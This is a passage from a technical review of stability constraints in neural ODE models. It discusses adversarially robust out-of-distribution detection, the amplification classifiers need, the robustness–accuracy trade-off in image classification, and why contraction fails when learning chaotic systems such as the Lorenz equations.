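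Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, used stability for a related task. Their system, AROS, has to recognise images that belong to none of the classes it was trained on. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on familiar images with adversarial training, and keep its feature extractor.
2. Fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, and draw artificial "unfamiliar" features from regions where that distribution has low density.
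3. Train an ODE block and a two-way classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar features, with penalties adapted from SODEF that should make both kinds stable equilibria.

The usual score for this task, AUROC, is the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, AROS scored 88.2% on clean images, and several of the eight other methods tested scored higher. When Mirzaei and Mathis applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to both sets, AROS averaged 81.8%, compared with 74.9% for the best of the other methods.

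The other methods differ from AROS in many ways, so it is more informative to compare AROS with the same method trained with ordinary cross-entropy instead of the stability loss. This change lowered the clean score from 88.2% to 81.4%. Across six pairs of datasets, including two with ImageNet as the familiar data, the stability loss added 1.9 to 6.8 points to the clean score. The gain under a PGD attack was much larger, from 17.6% to 80.1% on the CIFAR pair, but SODEF also appeared robust to such attacks and then failed stronger tests.

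It is also uncertain whether stability produced these gains. As printed, one of the penalties has the opposite sign from SODEF's. It favours positive diagonal entries in the Jacobian, which together with the other penalties would make the equilibria unstable. The sign is probably a misprint, but the eigenvalues of the trained model's Jacobian would show whether the equilibria are stable.

AROS's scores under corruption measure how well it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Even if it correctly recognises a foggy photograph of a dog as familiar, the classifier may still label it a cat. Flagging a photograph of a whale as unfamiliar avoids a misclassification but doesn't identify the whale. The scores are therefore not evidence that stable features improve a classifier's accuracy under distribution shift.

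## What does a stability condition cost, and when is it the wrong aim?

A classifier has to give different answers to inputs of different classes, even when those inputs are similar, so it must amplify some differences. A stability condition that prevents this amplification reduces accuracy. If a neural ODE models an unstable physical system, a stability condition also makes the model wrong.

### How much amplification a classifier needs

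Suppose two inputs of different classes are a distance d apart, and their outputs must differ by at least m. If we move in a straight line from one input to the other, the output travels at least m while the input travels d. The network therefore amplifies changes by a factor of at least m/d on average along the line, so at some point on it the network must amplify small changes by at least that factor.

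For example, let dx/dt = x − x³ run until time 3. The inputs −0.1 and 0.1 move to about −0.90 and 0.90, so the average amplification over the interval between them is 9.0. Tiny perturbations grow 20-fold at the midpoint, 0, but only 1.8-fold at the two inputs. The linear equation dx/dt = 0.73x leaves the two inputs about the same distance apart, but it amplifies every difference about 9-fold.

This matters if, say, the model chooses the positive class only when the output exceeds 0.5. The input 0.1 can then change by up to 0.071 under the first equation without changing class, but by only 0.044 under the second. A designer should therefore try to place the amplification between the classes, where few real inputs lie. Ordinary training already does this to some extent, since finite-time Lyapunov exponents peak near class boundaries. But a limit on the Lipschitz constant favours the second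 equation, which is linear and has a constant of 9, over the first, which has a constant of 20.

A stability condition restricts a model only if something fixes the scale of its outputs. A contracting ODE block can still classify well if the last layer magnifies the remaining differences between inputs. De Marinis and colleagues prove that neural ODE models can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if we limit either the Lipschitz constant of the flow map or the norms of the outer layers, but not if we limit both. Their example is approximating the function 10x with a network whose Lipschitz constant is 5. Between −1 and 1, the function rises by 20 and the network by at most 10, so the error is at least 5 at one of the endpoints.

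They also bound the damage from correcting a trained weight matrix A to A + Δ. If the last layer has norm 1, the outputs at time 1 move by at most

Cs(e^δ − 1)/δ,

where C is the greatest length the uncorrected state reaches, s is the largest factor by which Δ stretches a vector, and δ is the logarithmic norm allowed after the correction. With C = 10, s = 0.1 and δ = 1, the outputs move by at most 1.7. Retraining the other layers can recover some of the lost accuracy.

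### What contraction destroys

If an equation contracts at rate 5, the distance between any two solutions shrinks at least 148-fold by time 1. With 64 features, volumes shrink by a factor of about 10¹³⁹. The flow map is invertible, so this loses no information in exact arithmetic, but the inverse map magnifies errors at least 148-fold. If rounding or the solver changes the output by 0.001, the recovered input is off by about 0.15 or more, and the last layer cannot reliably distinguish inputs closer together than that.

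Contraction also causes vanishing gradients, since the gradient that reaches the feature extractor during training shrinks at least 148-fold too.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can also be too stable. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that they could alter the class content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss.

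Robust training can make the problem worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered 100 MNIST test images to make people see a different digit. For each image, their algorithm found the training image of another class that came closest after small rotations and shifts, and used it as a guide. An alteration succeeded if more than 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. Changes of up to 0.3 per pixel succeeded for 21% of the images, and changes of up to 0.4 succeeded for 37%. Changes made by hand, also of up to 0.4, succeeded for 88%.

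One tested model had a certificate for changes of up to 0.4, which guaranteed that 87% of test images would keep their original, correct class. On the altered images, the model's labels matched people's labels in 60% of cases for the automatic attack and 12% for the manual one. The certificate was valid, but it guaranteed the old label even when the image had become a different digit. A limit of 0.4 is also close to the point where robustness becomes impossible, since changes of 0.5 per pixel can turn any image uniformly grey.

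Simple distances between images do not match the differences people see. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, a change of Euclidean length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the bird in place. A distance that always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would solve this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as classifying the images. With such a distance, we could classify perfectly by finding the nearest labelled image.

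*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded attacks are more vulnerable than undefended ones to alterations that change an image's true class but not the classifier's prediction. These experiments did not use neural ODEs, but contraction in the Euclidean norm carries the same risk, because it shrinks differences in every direction, including those that turn one digit into another.

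### Swaps, rings and extra dimensions

Because trajectories never meet, no flow, stable or not, can swap −1 and 1 on a line, or move a disc and the ring around it to opposite sides of a straight line in the plane. When Dupont and colleagues trained a neural ODE on the swap, it mapped every input to 0, which gives the smallest squared error possible without a swap.

Dupont and colleagues remove the obstacle by appending zeros to the input, so that the state has extra dimensions to move through. With one extra coordinate z, the equation

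dx/dt = −πz, dz/dt = πx

rotates the plane by half a turn by time 1 and takes (x, 0) to (−x, 0). It swaps −1 and 1 and preserves all distances. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) proves that, without extra dimensions, a flow can represent only maps that preserve orientation, which this swap does not. According to *Equivariant Manifold Neural ODEs and Differential Invariants* (2024), doubling the number of dimensions is enough to approximate any smooth map that has a smooth inverse.

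Extra dimensions can also make a stable solution possible for the disc and the ring. Suppose the disc has radius 1 and the ring extends from radius 2 to radius 3. Each point x stays where it is in the plane, while an added coordinate z rises from 0 at the rate s(|x|), where s is 0 up to radius 1, increases linearly to 1 at radius 2, and stays at 1 beyond that. At time 1 the disc is at height 0 and the ring is at height 1, so a flat plane can separate them. No distance between inputs has grown by more than a factor of √2, whereas the trained two-dimensional model we saw earlier distorted the space heavily.

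The separation requirement still applies with extra dimensions. The disc and the ring are 1 apart, so the flow has to amplify some differences at least 10-fold to put them 10 apart in height. SODEF's impossibility result also still holds, so no continuous f can make almost all features asymptotically stable equilibria.

In Dupont and colleagues' image experiments, augmentation raised test accuracy from 96.4% to 98.2% on MNIST, from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.0% to 83.5% on SVHN. These figures are averages over five runs, and the models with and without augmentation had the same number of parameters. Dupont and colleagues also removed slices of the plane from the training data for the disc and ring. The ordinary neural ODE then had a large generalisation gap, while the augmented one reached almost zero loss on the missing slices.

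*Augmented Neural ODEs* (2019) calls augmented models more stable, meaning that training does not diverge and the solver needs fewer steps. It does not measure how the models respond to perturbed inputs. Many classifiers avoid the topological obstacle in another way, because a nonlinear feature extractor can rearrange the classes before they enter the ODE block. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) describes a simpler version, in which a learned affine map takes the input to a larger state.

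### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y in the rest. The other d features are weak, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

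With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless. But the average of all of them has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move this average to around −0.03y, which makes its sign almost always wrong. A classifier that relies only on the first feature withstands this attack, but it is only 95% accurate.

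No classifier can avoid this choice. The attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so in 95% of cases the first feature is right and the weak ones are wrong. Without an attack, the first feature disagrees with the weak ones in 5% of cases, and the weak ones are right. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore follow the first feature in at most a fifth of these disagreements. It can't distinguish them from the disagreements the attack creates, so under attack it is right at most about 19% of the time.

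Tsipras and colleagues also found that how adversarial training affects accuracy on clean images depends on the amount of training data. It improved accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when there were more.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes do not overlap the way the classes in this construction do. For each training image, they found the nearest image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel value. The smallest such distance was 0.737 on MNIST, where attacks usually change pixels by up to 0.1. It was 0.212 on CIFAR-10 and, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images, 0.094 on SVHN. Attacks on these two datasets usually change pixels by up to 0.031.

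If two classes are at least 2r apart, the function

f(x) = (distance to the negative class − distance to the positive class) / 2r

is at least 1 on the positive class and at most −1 on the negative class. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r, which is exactly the minimum m/d for m = 2 and d = 2r. The sign of f is always correct, and no perturbation shorter than r changes it. The amplification that separation requires is therefore compatible with both perfect accuracy and robustness.

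This proves that a good classifier exists, but not that training can find it. Computing f requires knowing every possible image of each class. With only the training images, f gives each input the class of the nearest training image, which works poorly for photographs. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

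The separation between images in a dataset also does not guarantee that an altered image keeps its true label. Half the minimum separation on MNIST is about 0.37, but when Tramèr and colleagues changed images by at most 0.3, people gave a fifth of them a different label.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the trade-off for robustness depended on the dataset. The table compares ordinary training with the strongest setting of TRADES. To measure sensitivity, they took the largest ratio of output change to pixel change they could find near each test image, then averaged these ratios over the images. The gap is in percentage points. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

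| Dataset | Training | Sensitivity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 23.1 | 99.5% | 86.0% | 0.5 |
| | TRADES | 1.4 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0.0% | 6.2 |
| | TRADES | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 14.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 32,229 | 93.5% | 7.9% | 4.3 |
| | TRADES | 200.9 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 4.4 |

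With TRADES, sensitivity on CIFAR-10 fell 33-fold while the generalisation gap more than doubled. This is direct evidence that lower sensitivity does not by itself make a network generalise better, although TRADES also changes the training objective in other ways. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods. On SVHN, they combined a milder setting of TRADES with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Adding dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%.

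De Marinis and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on neural ODEs. In their MNIST model, they varied the limit δ, which caps the growth of distances in the ODE block at a factor of e^δ, and retrained the outer layers with fixed norms.

| δ | e^δ | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 0.06 | FGSM, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 6.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 96.8% | 82.6% | 38.4% |
| −0.4 | 0.67 | 95.7% | 82.4% | 45.8% |
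| −1 | 0.37 | 93.1% | 77.5% | 41.2% |
| −2 | 0.14 | 90.3% | 73.9% | 41.8% |

Going from moderate expansion to none lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and brought large gains in accuracy under attack. Beyond mild contraction, accuracy under attack falls along with clean accuracy in the figures of De Marinis and colleagues, although they describe a trade-off in which robustness keeps improving as δ falls. The drop in accuracy under attack fits the separation requirement, because the last layer cannot magnify the shrunken margins. Stronger attacks than FGSM could change the best value of δ.

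The form of the equation may affect accuracy more than non-expansion itself does. In De Marinis and colleagues' other experiments, the non-expansive equation dx/dt = −Aᵀσ(Ax + b), whose symmetric Jacobian excludes rotations, reached 90.2% on clean MNIST images, compared with 96.8% for the model with δ = 0. On CIFAR-10 the same form was slightly more accurate than an ordinary neural ODE (75.2% against 74.6%), and on SVHN it was one percentage point less accurate.

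De Marinis and colleagues call the trade-off inevitable, citing *The troublesome kernel* (2020) by Nina Gottschling and colleagues. That work is about inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from a scan with fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Two quite different images can then produce almost the same measurements. If two images are 1 apart but their measurements are only 0.001 apart, a method that reconstructs both to within 0.1 gives outputs at least 0.8 apart, so it must amplify some differences at least 800-fold. This is the separation requirement with a tiny d, and it makes accuracy and stability incompatible for such problems, but not for classes that are far apart.

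### When the target itself is unstable

Researchers also use neural ODEs to learn the equations of physical systems from data. If the system is chaotic, nearby states really do move apart, and a good model has to reproduce this. A standard example is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere:

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The Lorenz system has Lyapunov exponents of about 0.9, 0 and −14.5, which are growth rates over infinite time. At a rate of 0.9, an error of one millionth grows to about 1 in 15 units of time. A model whose logarithmic norm is never positive cannot have a positive exponent. If the model is contracting, all its trajectories settle at a single equilibrium, whereas typical trajectories of the Lorenz system never settle.

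Accurate short-term predictions are not enough either. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained neural ODEs on 10,000 points to predict the Lorenz system 0.01 time units ahead. One model had an average relative error below 5% on test points, but its long trajectories did not resemble the real system's. They then added a penalty for errors in the Jacobian of this short-time map. The table gives the distance between the true and learned long-run distributions of states, and the combined error in the three Lyapunov exponents.

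| Network | Training loss | Distance between distributions | Error in exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Predictions only | 18.97 | 9.70 |
| | Predictions and Jacobian | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Residual | Predictions only | 1.36 | 10.85 |
| | Predictions and Jacobian | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Fourier neural operator | Predictions only | 10.54 | 22.16 |
| | Predictions and Jacobian | 1.31 | 0.05 |

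The models trained only on predictions got the positive exponent roughly right. Their main error was in the negative exponent, which describes how fast states return to the attractor (the thin set that trajectories approach and then stay on). This may be partly because points on the attractor contain little information about what happens off it. But adding training data from off the attractor did not correct the long-run statistics.

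Park and colleagues explain the benefit of an accurate Jacobian through shadowing. For an idealised class of chaotic systems, if a learned map is close to the true one in both its values and its derivatives, then some true trajectory stays close to each learned trajectory. This true trajectory may not be typical of the system, so the theorem has to assume that it usually is. In one of their examples, a modified tent map, this assumption fails, and the model learned the wrong Lyapunov exponents despite an accurate Jacobian.

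Estimating the true Jacobian of a large system also takes a lot of computation. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko (2026) instead trains the model to match how small neighbourhoods on the attractor stretch and shrink, and reports much more accurate Jacobians. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) also includes expansion rates among the properties a learned model should reproduce. *Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (2026) compares the model's long-run distribution of states with the system's, because even a qualitatively correct model soon departs from the observed trajectory.

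A model of a chaotic system still needs one kind of stability, in which states near the attractor return to it even though neighbouring trajectories on the attractor move apart. In *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026), a Lorenz model trained on single steps without derivatives lacked this stability. Its x and y coordinates reached about 1,000, while on the true attractor they stay below 30.
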